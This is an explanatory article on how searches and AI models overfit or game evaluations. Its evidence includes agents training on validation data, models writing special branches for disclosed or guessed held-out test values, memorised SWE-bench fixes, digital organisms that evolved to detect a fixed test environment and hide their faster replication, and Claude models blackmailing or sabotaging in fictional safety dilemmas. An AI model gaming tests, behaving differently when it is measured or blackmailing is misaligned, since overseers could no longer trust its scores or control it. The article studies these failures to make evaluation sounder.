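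One-bit feedback did not visibly reduce overfitting here, because the searches with full scores had not overfitted either. It did provide a useful guaranteed margin of error without reducing performance. On the five classification tasks, this margin was between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points, depending on the task and checkpoint. Validation and held-out accuracy actually differed by at most 1.9 points.

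### When agents could read the validation data

Bertran and colleagues then encouraged overfitting by giving the explorer the validation examples and labels and telling it that its only objective was to maximise the validation score. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score in relative terms. The agents had trained their models on the validation data, for example by adding it to the training set.

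These gains disappeared when a reproducer without the validation data followed a description of up to 128 tokens. A drop of more than 5% from the explorer to the reproducer identified all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged six of the other 64.

The experiment changed both the instruction and the access to data, so it cannot show how much each mattered. On five of the tasks, the researchers also used smaller validation sets, with only 200 images for CIFAR-10, and some tasks had incorrect labels that rewarded memorisation. Yet agents trained on the validation data in all eight tasks, including the three where only the instruction and access had changed. They could not have done this without access to the examples, whatever the instruction.

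The failure to reproduce the gains also does not show that the strategies were complicated. "Train on the validation data" is a very short description, but the reproducer had no validation data and was told to ignore any advice to use it. The method works because it removes the data the gain depended on. It would miss a shortcut present in both the training and validation data, since a reproducer could learn it from the training data.

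### What makes reuse safe?

The size of the test set matters most when the main danger is choosing a model that scored well by luck. Suppose 300 models each have a true accuracy of 94% and make independent mistakes. The highest score among them would be about one point too high on 5,000 images, and about four points too high on the 200 images in the CIFAR-10 stress test.

Schneider and colleagues analysed the effect of dataset size in 14,400 random hyperparameter searches, each of which tried 500 configurations on a dataset of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. They counted a search as overfitted if it had replaced an earlier incumbent with one that did worse on test data. The odds of overfitting were 47% lower with 5,000 examples than with 500. Many of the searches on 500 examples used a single 20% validation split, which contains only 100 examples.

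When no more data is available, the evaluator can use the existing data more thoroughly. In five-fold cross-validation, the evaluator divides the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Repeating this five times with different divisions reduced the odds of overfitting by 38% compared with a single split, but it requires training 25 models for every configuration.

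Reserving a separate set for choosing the final configuration is a less reliable remedy. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque in which doing so made the final models worse because it left less data for the search. AIRA2 also gained little from its separate selection set.

In Schneider and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of overfitting rose until the search reached about the 380th configuration, then levelled off. The type of candidate mattered more. The odds for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, were five times those for Elastic Net, a simple linear method.

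Bayesian optimisation uses earlier scores to choose the next configuration, whereas random search ignores them. In searches of 250 configurations, two Bayesian methods had 9% and 21% higher odds of overfitting than random search, but when they did overfit, the relative loss was about a quarter smaller. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the methods' internal models may smooth out some of the noise in the scores.

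Reuse is therefore safest when the test set contains thousands of examples, the search receives little feedback, the candidates are limited to a few general choices, and the search cannot read the tests. Program search often does not meet these conditions. In Gallego's benchmarks, for example, the model received exact speeds for only a few known settings. A program with a separate branch for each setting can fit those speeds far more closely than a change of learning rate could.

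## What happens when the search can guess the held-out tests?

A held-out test exposes shortcuts only if the search cannot predict it. Suppose the courier company withholds a crate capacity of 120 kg, but manufacturers sell crates in only four capacities. A language model with this catalogue information can write special code for all four without opening a test file. The task description might also reveal the held-out capacity by mistake, or the test might be in the model's training data. The resulting program would pass the test but could still pack badly at any capacity not named in its code.

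### Settings that the task description gave away

Three of the task descriptions in Gallego's cryptographic benchmark accidentally revealed the held-out setting. Two of these tasks compute hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. The third does arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, the modulus, as hours do at 12 on a clock.

| Task | Setting in the search | Held-out setting | What the description disclosed |
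|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak, a hash function | The SHA3-256 version | The SHAKE128 version | The name SHAKE128 and its parameters |
| Kyber, an encryption standard | Modulus 3,329 | Modulus 8,380,417, from the signature standard Dilithium | That the modulus is one of these two |
| WOTS, a signature method that uses chains of hashes | 16-byte hashes | 32-byte hashes | The 32-byte width |

Three models worked on each task, and four of the nine winning programs had a branch for the disclosed held-out setting. Gemini's Keccak program, for example, checked for SHAKE128's exact parameters and then ran code written for that version. It ran 10.4 times as fast as the starting program on the search's settings and 15.7 times as fast on the held-out one. The other three ran between 4.08 and 16.3 times as fast on the held-out setting. Judged by scores alone, all four seemed to transfer very well.

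The other five programs had no such branch and also passed, so these runs could not show whether the four programs had needed the disclosure.

### Repeating the search without the disclosure

To find out, Gallego ran each model on each of the three tasks twice more, once with the original description and once with the held-out setting removed from it. The tests were the same in both runs. The table shows each winning program's speed on the held-out setting as a multiple of the starting program's. An asterisk marks a program with a branch for that setting.

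| Task | Model | Setting disclosed | Setting removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak | Opus 4.7 | 14.03 | 15.95 |
| Keccak | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.30* | 11.01 |
| Keccak | GPT-5.5 | 10.49* | 10.53 |
| Kyber | Opus 4.7 | Wrong answers | 2.29 |
| Kyber | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| Kyber | GPT-5.5 | 2.31* | 0.68 |
| WOTS | Opus 4.7 | 17.43 | 16.82 |
| WOTS | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.33* | 20.32 |
| WOTS | GPT-5.5 | 20.90 | 20.79* |

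All four branches that followed the disclosure disappeared when Gallego removed it. The number of programs that passed hardly changed, from seven of nine with the disclosure to eight of nine without it. The special branches in Keccak and WOTS were unnecessary because the held-out setting uses the same core calculation as the search's settings, so a program that speeds up this calculation does well on both.

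Changing the modulus in Kyber changes the arithmetic. With the disclosure, GPT-5.5 wrote separate code for each modulus, and its program ran at 1.90 times the starting program's speed on the search's modulus and 2.31 times on the held-out one. Without the disclosure, its program ran at 2.95 times the starting speed on the search's modulus but only 0.68 times on the held-out one. Gallego concludes that the disclosure had hidden a failure to generalise.

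That conclusion rests on one run of each kind, and the other two Kyber results moved just as far in the opposite direction. Opus went from wrong answers to 2.29 and Gemini from 0.54 to 2.17, although none of their programs had a branch for the held-out modulus. Chance could therefore account for much of GPT-5.5's drop. The evidence that disclosure led to the branches is better, because SHAKE128's parameters and Dilithium's modulus appeared in programs only when the description had supplied them. But disclosure did not always lead to a branch. In the original runs, GPT-5.5 wrote one for the disclosed setting in WOTS but not in Keccak, and it did the reverse in the repeat.

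When Gallego removed the hash width from the WOTS description, GPT-5.5 still wrote a program that handled a range of widths, including the held-out width of 32 bytes. This is the usual width in SPHINCS+, a published signature scheme that uses hash chains of this kind, so a model can guess it from general knowledge. Removing a value from the description therefore protects a test only if the model would not guess it.

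### When is a branch for every value legitimate?

GPT-5.5's guess did no harm, because the program had equally good code for every width it covered. It ran 20.7 times as fast as the starting program on the search's settings and 20.8 times as fast on the held-out setting. Gallego objects to special branches only when a program has fast code for the values expected in the tests but not for the others.

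Whether a program can neglect other moduli depends on the target distribution. If users need only the Kyber and Dilithium moduli, a program with fast code for both has not overfitted. GPT-5.5's original Kyber program would suit those users, since it ran about four times as fast as the starting program on each modulus. But Gallego asked for programs that work with whatever parameters they receive, and passing on a disclosed modulus is no evidence of how a program performs on a third. An evaluator who wants general programs needs a test value that the description does not list. If the list is complete, the evaluator can test every value on it.

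Graders do not always agree on whether a description discloses the held-out test. A description has to specify which inputs are allowed, and a short list of allowed values will include the held-out one. The second language model that graded Gallego's cases did not treat the two listed Kyber moduli as a disclosure. Gallego did, and revised his definition to include short lists. By that definition, a fourth description, for another hash function, Poseidon2, probably disclosed its held-out setting too. It listed sizes 2, 3 and 4, of which the search used 3 and the held-out test used 4. Opus wrote equally tuned code for all three sizes, which Gallego counts as legitimate. Its program was 63% faster than the starting program on the size used in the search and 6% faster on the held-out size.

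### Why a short list of values is unsafe

Gallego calls a test parameter an enumerable axis if it has so few likely values that a program can have a branch for each. His theorems compare enumerable axes with parameters that have too many values to list. They use these quantities:

- $\mu$ is the probability of the likeliest value.
- $L$ is the number of values that a program can name in its branches.
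- $\sigma$ is the most by which a branch can raise or lower the score on a value, relative to a reference program.
- $N$ is the number of tests, $S(c)$ is candidate $c$'s measured score and $J(c)$ is its true score, as before.

If the program lists $L$ values, and no value has a probability above $\mu$ of being drawn, then the chance that the list includes a single held-out value drawn at random is at most $L\mu$.

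The theorems cover a set of $N$ tests that the search uses repeatedly. If a program can sort the tests into $m$ equally likely groups, the attack described earlier, which finds out which groups have more tests in the sample, inflates its score by at least $\frac{1}{8}\sigma\sqrt{m/N}$ on average. When $L\mu$ is below one half, a program that can only name values cannot form such groups. All the values it does not name fall into one group, which has more than half of the total probability. Its expected inflation is then limited:

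$$\mathbb{E}\big[S(c) - J(c)\big] \le 2\sigma L\sqrt{\mu/N}.$$

The proof has four steps.

1. Let $p_b$ be the probability of value $b$ and $n_b$ the number of tests that have it. A program gains from luck by doing well on values that come up more often than expected. Value $b$ contributes $\sigma v_b (n_b - Np_b)/N$ to the inflation, where $v_b$ is between −1 and 1 and describes how well the program does on that value.
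2. The program treats all unnamed values alike, so they share one $v$. Subtracting this number from every $v_b$ leaves the total unchanged, because the differences $n_b - Np_b$ add up to zero. Only the $L$ named values still contribute, each with a factor between −2 and 2.
3. On average, $n_b$ differs from $Np_b$ by no more than its standard deviation, which is at most $\sqrt{N\mu}$.
4. Adding up the $L$ named values gives at most $2L\sqrt{N\mu}\times\sigma/N = 2\sigma L\sqrt{\mu/N}$.

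For example, an evaluator of the Kyber task could withhold either a modulus or a problem size. Cryptographic standards use only a handful of moduli, such as 3,329, 8,380,417 and 12,289. Suppose there are four possible moduli and 100,000 possible sizes, with each modulus equally likely and each size equally likely. The table compares what a program could gain from four branches.

| | Modulus | Size |
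|---|---|---|
| Probability of the likeliest value, $\mu$ | 25% | 0.001% |
| Chance that the program has named a single held-out value | 100% | 0.004% |
| Expected inflation on 2,048 reused tests | At least $0.0055\sigma$ | At most $0.0006\sigma$ |

The inflation is small in both cases because 2,048 tests average out most of the luck. The chance of naming the held-out value differs far more between the two cases, and it matters most for a suite like Gallego's, which has one held-out setting per task. His example allows 128 named values, far more than the handful of standard moduli. With 128 values, the attack gains at least $0.031\sigma$ on an enumerable axis and about $0.14\sigma$ in simulation, while the limit for the size is $0.018\sigma$.

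Drawing from a long list helps only if no value on it is much more likely than the rest. Gallego suggests drawing sizes log-uniformly, so that a size between 1,000 and 2,000 is as likely as one between 10,000 and 20,000. This makes each small size more likely than each large one. With sizes from 1,000 to 101,000, the most likely size would have a probability of about 0.02%, more than 20 times the figure in the table.

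The limit also requires the list of named values to be fixed before the evaluator draws the tests, because step 3 fails if the list is chosen using the values drawn. Suppose a search can read the 2,048 sizes and its program names 128 of them. If the program scores $\sigma$ higher on each, its measured score rises by at least $128\sigma/2{,}048 \approx 0.06\sigma$, more than three times the supposed limit, while its true score barely changes. A long list of possible values therefore protects tests only while their values stay secret. It would not have stopped the models from writing branches for the search's own settings, which they could see.

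Even when the values are secret, the limit applies only to branches that name individual values. A program can also split the sizes into ranges, and two ranges, one up to 50,000 and one above, cover all 100,000 sizes. In Gallego's simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, an attack that used ranges inflated the score more than 40 times as much as one that named individual values. The theorem also does not cover programs fitted to the distribution of the data, which need not recognise any setting.

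### Choosing a value that the model would not guess

A parameter can have thousands of possible values and still be predictable if people tend to use only a few of them. Sizes in graphics-chip programs are often powers of two. There are 1,985 whole numbers from 64 to 2,048 but only six powers of two, so six branches would cover every size a model is likely to predict.

This is why the held-out grid widths of 1,536 and 192 exposed GPT-5.5's two physics programs, whose special branches covered only powers of two. GPT-5.5 explained one branch by saying "the benchmark sizes are already known". One program fell from 1.09 times the starting speed on the search's settings to 0.88 times on the held-out width, and the other fell from 1.33 to 1.01.

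Avoiding powers of two is not always enough. One task in Gallego's scientific benchmark draws random samples from a probability distribution over several variables. The search used 8, 16 and 32 variables, and the held-out test used 24. Opus wrote branches for 8 and 16 and sent every other number to its code for 32, which gave wrong answers for 24. GPT-5.5 wrote branches for 8, 16, 24 and 32, plus general code for any other number, and ran 18.6 times as fast as the starting program on the held-out test.

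GPT-5.5's program was sound, but the held-out test, which used 24 variables, timed only a branch written for that number and not the general code. Gemini's program used general code for 24 variables and ran 17.6 times as fast as the starting program, so its result is better evidence of speed with other numbers of variables. A test with 23 variables would have timed the general code in both programs. Drawing the held-out value at random from the whole target range is safer, since a person is likely to pick a number that a model would also guess.

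### Answers remembered from training

A model may not need to guess the held-out tests if its training data included the answers. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its tasks come from public projects that also publish the developers' fixes and tests online. The benchmark withholds the tests during an attempt, but a model may already have learned them in training.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents such recall in models from three companies. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had checked for fairness. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a new option, `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the Django web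 framework had added this option around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three recalled details of some fixes that they could hardly have worked out:

- Given part of one sentence from a task description, GPT-5.2 named the right function and wrote the exact lines that the developers had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word.
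- Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

GPT-5 could see the correct fixes and might have leaked hints about them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand. These examples show that the models remembered some tasks, but OpenAI does not report how many. Remembering a fix was especially helpful on this benchmark because many of its tests were unfair. Of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4%, such as tests that required a function name the description never mentioned. A model that solves the stated problem may fail such a test unless it remembers the fix.

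Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how common recall is. They gave models a task's number and a few facts from its description, then added facts in stages, but never showed them the project's code. Human experts judged whether each answer contained details that the model had not been told. For every model, they found signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recall of parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

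The 65% includes cases where a model named only the right file or function, which someone who knows the project might work out from the problem report. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) found that models could name the faulty file up to 76% of the time from the report alone, but this too might reflect knowledge of the project rather than memorised answers. The 18% is stronger evidence of memorisation.

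Chen and colleagues also perturbed the tasks by rewording the problem reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. The share of tasks solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. In the three models where they tested each change separately, renaming alone lowered the share by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the reports lowered it by at most 2.0.

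To check whether the changes had simply made the tasks harder, the researchers applied them to 110 tasks created after the release of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the changes. But on SWE-bench Verified, the changes had reduced the number of tasks it solved by about a quarter. The same reduction here would be only four or five tasks, so random variation could have masked it.

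Renaming can also lower a score for reasons other than remembered answers. Chen and colleagues' renaming could turn `QuerySet`, Django's name for a set of database results, into `LedgerSuite`, which is less informative even to a newcomer. It also makes general knowledge of Django less useful, although that knowledge benefits anyone who wants help with a Django project. In one example, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to find and fix the faulty code, but submitted the same fix.

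### Recall during reinforcement learning

Recall can also make a search appear to work when its feedback contains no information. Reinforcement learning had improved the mathematics scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the models had already seen the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public test set. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, neither model completed any.

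Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, while random rewards produced no reliable gain. They conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by bringing out memorized answers. They attribute this to the training method, which stops rewarding an increase in a word's probability once that probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value. A word with a probability of 85% can never reach that limit, which would be 102%, so training with random rewards tends to make likely words even more likely.

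Part of the original gain came from the model learning to give its answers in the expected format. The new problems were also pure arithmetic, unlike those in MATH-500, so the two experiments differ in more than whether the model had seen the problems. Even without this comparison, the completion test is strong evidence of memorisation.

### New and private tests

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Using its questioning procedure, it had found fewer and milder cases of recall on SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. The best models' success rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months.

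The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. The reason was the quality of the tasks, not recall. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken, many because their tests either demanded details missing from the description or accepted incomplete fixes. Developers had written the original reports and tests to collaborate with each other, not as self-contained exam questions. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for evaluation.

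Some test sets are private from the start. For GDPval, OpenAI has professionals write tasks from their own fields, and trained reviewers grade the results. Keeping the tasks private reduces the risk that answers end up in training data, but writing and grading them this way is expensive. Tests written after a model's release, like Chen and colleagues' 110 newer tasks, avoid the problem for that model but not for later ones. Generated problems, like Wu and colleagues' arithmetic, are easy to replace and have far too many possible versions for a model to memorise, but they cover only tasks that a program can generate and check.

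Developers can also keep a public benchmark and remove the tasks that a model seems to remember. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, Anthropic did this when it reported SWE-bench results for Claude Opus 4.7. *SWE Atlas* also checks its own tasks by comparing models' solutions with the reference solutions. Opus 4.7 scored 0.10 and 0.16 on two measures of similarity, where copies would score close to 1. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but a model that remembered only which file to change, or an option like `edit_only`, could still write a solution that looks quite different from the reference.

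## What happens when the search knows the test distribution but not the tests?

A search can exploit what the tests have in common even if it cannot predict any individual test. For example, if no test list contains a parcel lighter than 20 kg, the search can produce a packing program that relies on this. That helps users whose parcels follow the same pattern, but it makes the program's test score misleading for everyone else.

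### Digital organisms that hid their speed

Charles Ofria studies evolution in digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves. In his system, organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, and so replicated faster. Lehman and colleagues recount how Ofria once tried to block every mutation that raised the replication rate, because he wanted to study a different trait, resistance to harmful mutations. Each time an organism mutated, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

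The organisms' replication rates stayed constant at first but then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop replicating. They passed because they appeared not to replicate, then replicated faster than their parents in the ordinary environment. Random mutation and selection were enough to produce programs that behaved differently under test, because its fixed inputs distinguished the test from ordinary conditions.

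Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the ordinary environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, after which it could replicate faster.

The test distribution was now exactly right, but a single short test was still a noisy measurement. If an organism performs a task with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent tests, it gets through all of them without performing it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For an organism that performs the task half the time, ten tests would cut that chance from 50% to 0.1%, but one that performs it 5% of the time would still get through about 60% of the time. More tests limit the size of the advantage that can go undetected, but small advantages can add up over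 generations if the system compares each mutant only with its parent.

Ofria finally stopped the increase by measuring replication in the ordinary environment. His system tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms benefited from the tasks only by replicating faster, which the system now measured, so they could not keep the advantage and hide it. The account gives no replication rates. It shows that such evasions can evolve, but not how quickly or how often.

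### When is it right to fit the test distribution?

Ofria could copy the target distribution exactly because he had created it, but most evaluators can only estimate theirs. Whiteson and colleagues call it uncertainty overfitting when a designer fits a candidate to a known test distribution and the candidate then does badly in a different target distribution. Their example is a program that keeps a helicopter hovering in the wind. Each trial draws a new wind velocity, so the designer cannot prepare for a particular wind. But a designer who knows the distribution can prepare for its typical winds, and these may differ from real winds if whoever wrote the distribution knew little about them.

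The error in a measured score therefore has two parts. Let $D$ be the test distribution and $D^*$ the target distribution. Let $S(c)$ be candidate $c$'s average score on the tests, and let $J_D(c)$ and $J_{D^*}(c)$ be its average scores over the whole of each distribution. Then

$$S(c) - J_{D^*}(c) = \big[S(c) - J_D(c)\big] + \big[J_D(c) - J_{D^*}(c)\big].$$

The first bracket comes from chance in which tests were drawn, and it shrinks as the number of tests grows. The second comes from testing on the wrong distribution, so drawing more tests from $D$ doesn't change it. If scores have a range of $B$, the size of the second bracket is at most $B\delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D^*$ give to any set of cases. Suppose the courier company's parcel generator is accurate except that it omits a kind of order that makes up 10% of real orders.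 Then $\delta = 0.1$, and the omission can shift the average score by at most ten points on a 100-point scale.

When the two distributions are identical, the second bracket is zero and specialising does users no harm. Whiteson and colleagues call a candidate that specialises in this way "fitted", and consider fitting always desirable. Fitting may even be the only way to improve, because the No Free Lunch theorems, which they cite, prove that under certain assumptions all algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. An algorithm can therefore outperform its rivals only on some of them.

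When $D$ is an approximation, search tends to make the second bracket larger. An edit that slightly improves performance on $D$ but ruins performance everywhere else still raises the score, so the acceptance rule keeps it. The average can also hide which customers are affected, since a ten-point error may mean that the program fails completely for one customer in ten.

### Exploiting ranges and averages

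A program can't list tests that are individually unpredictable, as the theorems on enumerable axes show, but it can still fit their distribution. It can do this by dividing the possible values into ranges, as in Gallego's simulation with 25,600 equally likely values. The attacker received 50 one-bit answers, each revealing which of two groups had more tests in the sample.

When each group is a single value, 50 pairs of groups cover only 100 values, or 0.4% of the total. This attack raised the score by 0.017 times the theoretical envelope, $\sigma\sqrt{k/N}$, where $k$ is the number of bits, $N$ is the number of tests and $\sigma$ is the most a program can shift its score on a group. When the attacker instead divided all the values into 100 equal ranges, the pairs covered every test and the score rose by 0.792 times the envelope.

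The second figure follows from a short calculation. Each range holds about $N/2k$ tests, so the difference between two ranges has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N/k}$ and an average size of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{N/k}$. Each extra test adds $\sigma/N$ to the score. Over $k$ pairs, this gives $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma\sqrt{k/N}$, or about 0.798 times the envelope. The attacker needs to know the distribution to divide it into equally likely ranges.

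That gain still comes from luck in a reused sample, so fresh tests from the same distribution would remove it. But programs fitted to the averages of the data keep their gains on fresh tests, as with the two winning programs for Gallego's bucket task, by Opus and Gemini. In this task, parallel threads have to wait for each other when they need the same bucket, and both programs handled these collisions in a way that suited the even spread of numbers in the search's tests.

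The held-out test used a skewed distribution in which the $r$-th most common value appears in proportion to $1/r^{1.5}$. With 1,000 buckets, this would send about 39% of the numbers to the busiest bucket, compared with 0.1% under an even spread. Threads queued for the busiest buckets, so the speedups fell from 8.36 and 6.87 to 1.18 and 1.02.

Users with evenly spread numbers would still get the full speedup. Those with skewed numbers would be no worse off than with the starting program, but it would be a mistake to promise them an eightfold gain. Under Gallego's 5% threshold, Opus's result of 1.18 also counted as a successful transfer, although the program had lost about 98% of its extra speed.

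### Packing rules that depend on item sizes

Evolved bin-packing programs show how a rule can exploit the range of item sizes it was evolved on. FunSearch produced several for online bin packing, in which a program must place each item as it arrives, without information about later items. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) explains why these programs beat standard methods. One of them was evolved on items of 20 to 100 units and bins that hold 150.

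Suppose a bin has 60 units left and the next item takes 45. Best Fit, a standard method that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it, might use this bin and leave 15 units, which no later item could fill. FunSearch's program never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units. It uses a bin where the item would leave at most 7 units, or otherwise one where it would leave more than 21, opening a new bin if necessary. On lists of 500 items, the program used about 2% fewer bins than Best Fit. On lists of fewer than 90, it did worse on average because it leaves spaces that only later items can fill.

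A second program was evolved on item sizes from a Weibull distribution, in this case a single-peaked curve with few small items. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, compared it with other methods on this distribution and on others. On lists of 5,000 items from the same distribution, it used 0.69% more bins than the theoretical minimum, while Best Fit used 4.14% more. A company whose items follow this distribution would save about 345 bins for every 10,000 in the theoretical minimum, which is a good reason to specialise.

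Sim and colleagues ran ten methods on 6,064 lists from 12 other datasets. The Weibull program came last on every dataset. On average, it used 113.21% more bins than the minimum, compared with 5.85% for Best Fit. One of the datasets also had Weibull item sizes but with different parameters, so changing the parameters was enough to make the program perform poorly.

The program that avoids gaps of 8 to 21 units, however, came second overall, behind Best Fit. Judging by its code, it may have done well on unfamiliar data because its special rule seldom applied. In nine of the 12 datasets, the bins hold 1,000 units or more, so such small gaps probably arise less often. When they do not arise, the program puts each item in the first bin with room, which is a sound general method.

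A test can differ from the data used in the search and still miss this kind of dependence. *POETS* (2026), following FunSearch's original procedure, evolves programs on lists of 5,000 items and treats lists of 10,000 as an unfamiliar distribution, although the item sizes still follow the same Weibull curve. FunSearch's program did better on the longer lists, with 0.32% excess bins instead of 0.68%, as one would expect of a rule that benefits from having many items.

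### Puzzle formats, known attacks and test-like training

A search can exploit a shared format as much as a shared range of sizes. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, a solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation keeps the test puzzles private and makes each one different, so that memorised answers are useless.

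*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a model can prepare for private test puzzles that nobody has leaked. The model writes new puzzles in the same format, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that led to them. After millions of puzzles, its training covers the format so densely that a private puzzle requires little new reasoning.

The foundation believes that this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. It cites a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt represented colours as numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model's reasoning correctly described 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is good evidence that the model had learned about the benchmark, but weak evidence that it was trained on generated puzzles, since it could have learned the colour code from the public ones.

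*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. Better reasoning and better coverage of the format could both have contributed, and testing on more private puzzles of the same kind would not show how much each did.

Go programs have a similar problem with attacks. An opponent can beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, by luring it into building a ring of stones that it wrongly treats as safe. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. The programs had learned to resist the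 attacks they trained on but still could not reliably judge whether such rings were safe.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training on test-like cases can also make a safety test misleading. Their test placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers then generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas. Training the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the unethical option lowered the rate to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

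In a much smaller set of conversations, a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on them matched the best result on the original test with about 1/28 as much data, and also improved the audit results. The difference from the test does not explain this success by itself. The researchers also had a model rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate was 19%.

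Kutasov and colleagues think direct training makes sense for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one known trick for bypassing safeguards. They object to it here because the dilemmas were meant to represent a much broader problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations, although the two models also differ in other ways.

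### Hiding the distribution

Keeping the distribution secret, as in the methodology described earlier, makes it harder for the search to specialise. But the search still needs examples, and these soon reveal common features. A condition present in 5% of environments has a 72% chance of appearing at least once among 25 examples. FunSearch evolved its rule about gaps on 20 lists of 120 items, which were enough to show that no item was smaller than 20. Secrecy also doesn't correct a distribution that differs from real use.

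The foundation's third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, therefore uses private tests that are deliberately different from the public ones. The tests are games on a coloured grid, which a player must work out without instructions. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for competitions. ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 also use a wider range of mechanics than the public ones and overlap little with them.

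This design is expensive. The foundation set up its own game studio, had ten people try each game, and accepted only games that at least two of them could finish. Because all the games share a format, a developer could still train on thousands of lookalikes or write software that guides a model through games of this type. The foundation tries to keep scores obtained this way off its official leaderboard, but it cannot fully check how a commercial model was trained.

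In an early experiment, researchers wrote guiding software for three public games, and the foundation then tested it on the whole public set. On a version of one game outside those three, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the software and 97.1% with it. On another game outside the three, it scored 0% both times. The gains from such preparation therefore carried over very unevenly in this example, although the foundation concludes that gains on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

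### Adding and shifting distributions

An evaluator can also test on several distributions, or draw one at random for each trial, as in the meta-generalised methodology. A program that must do well on all of them gives up gains it could make by specialising in one. Best Fit was the best all-round method in Sim and colleagues' comparison, but it needed those 345 extra bins per 10,000 on the Weibull lists.

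The number of distributions matters as well as the number of tests. If the evaluator chooses 12 sources at random, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that, with 95% confidence, their average overstates a single program's true score by no more than 35% of the score range, however many lists each source supplies. There is even less assurance if researchers simply used 12 sources they had available.

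As a less demanding approach, Herrmann and Pallez suggest making the program's dependence on the distribution explicit. They reduced FunSearch's programs to a simple rule with two thresholds, one for a tight fit and one for the smallest gap worth leaving open. A user can reset both in minutes on a laptop when item sizes change. With thresholds chosen for each distribution, the best version of the rule beat the evolved programs on every distribution they tried. The rule still needs lists with many items, few of them small. If bins hold 100 units and the second threshold is 21, it can use up to 27% more bins than necessary on an unsuitable list.

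A deliberate shift changes something that all the search's tests share, as Gallego did when he skewed the numbers in the bucket task. The evaluator has to choose a property that the program depends on. Sim and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find hundreds of lists, each with one packing method that beat the rest, then checked how each method did on the lists where another method had won. Another FunSearch program did best, coming within 1% of the winner on 28% of those lists, but it ranked only eighth of ten on the 12 datasets. Sim and colleagues had varied the order of the items but drawn all their sizes from 20 to 100, the range on which the program had evolved.

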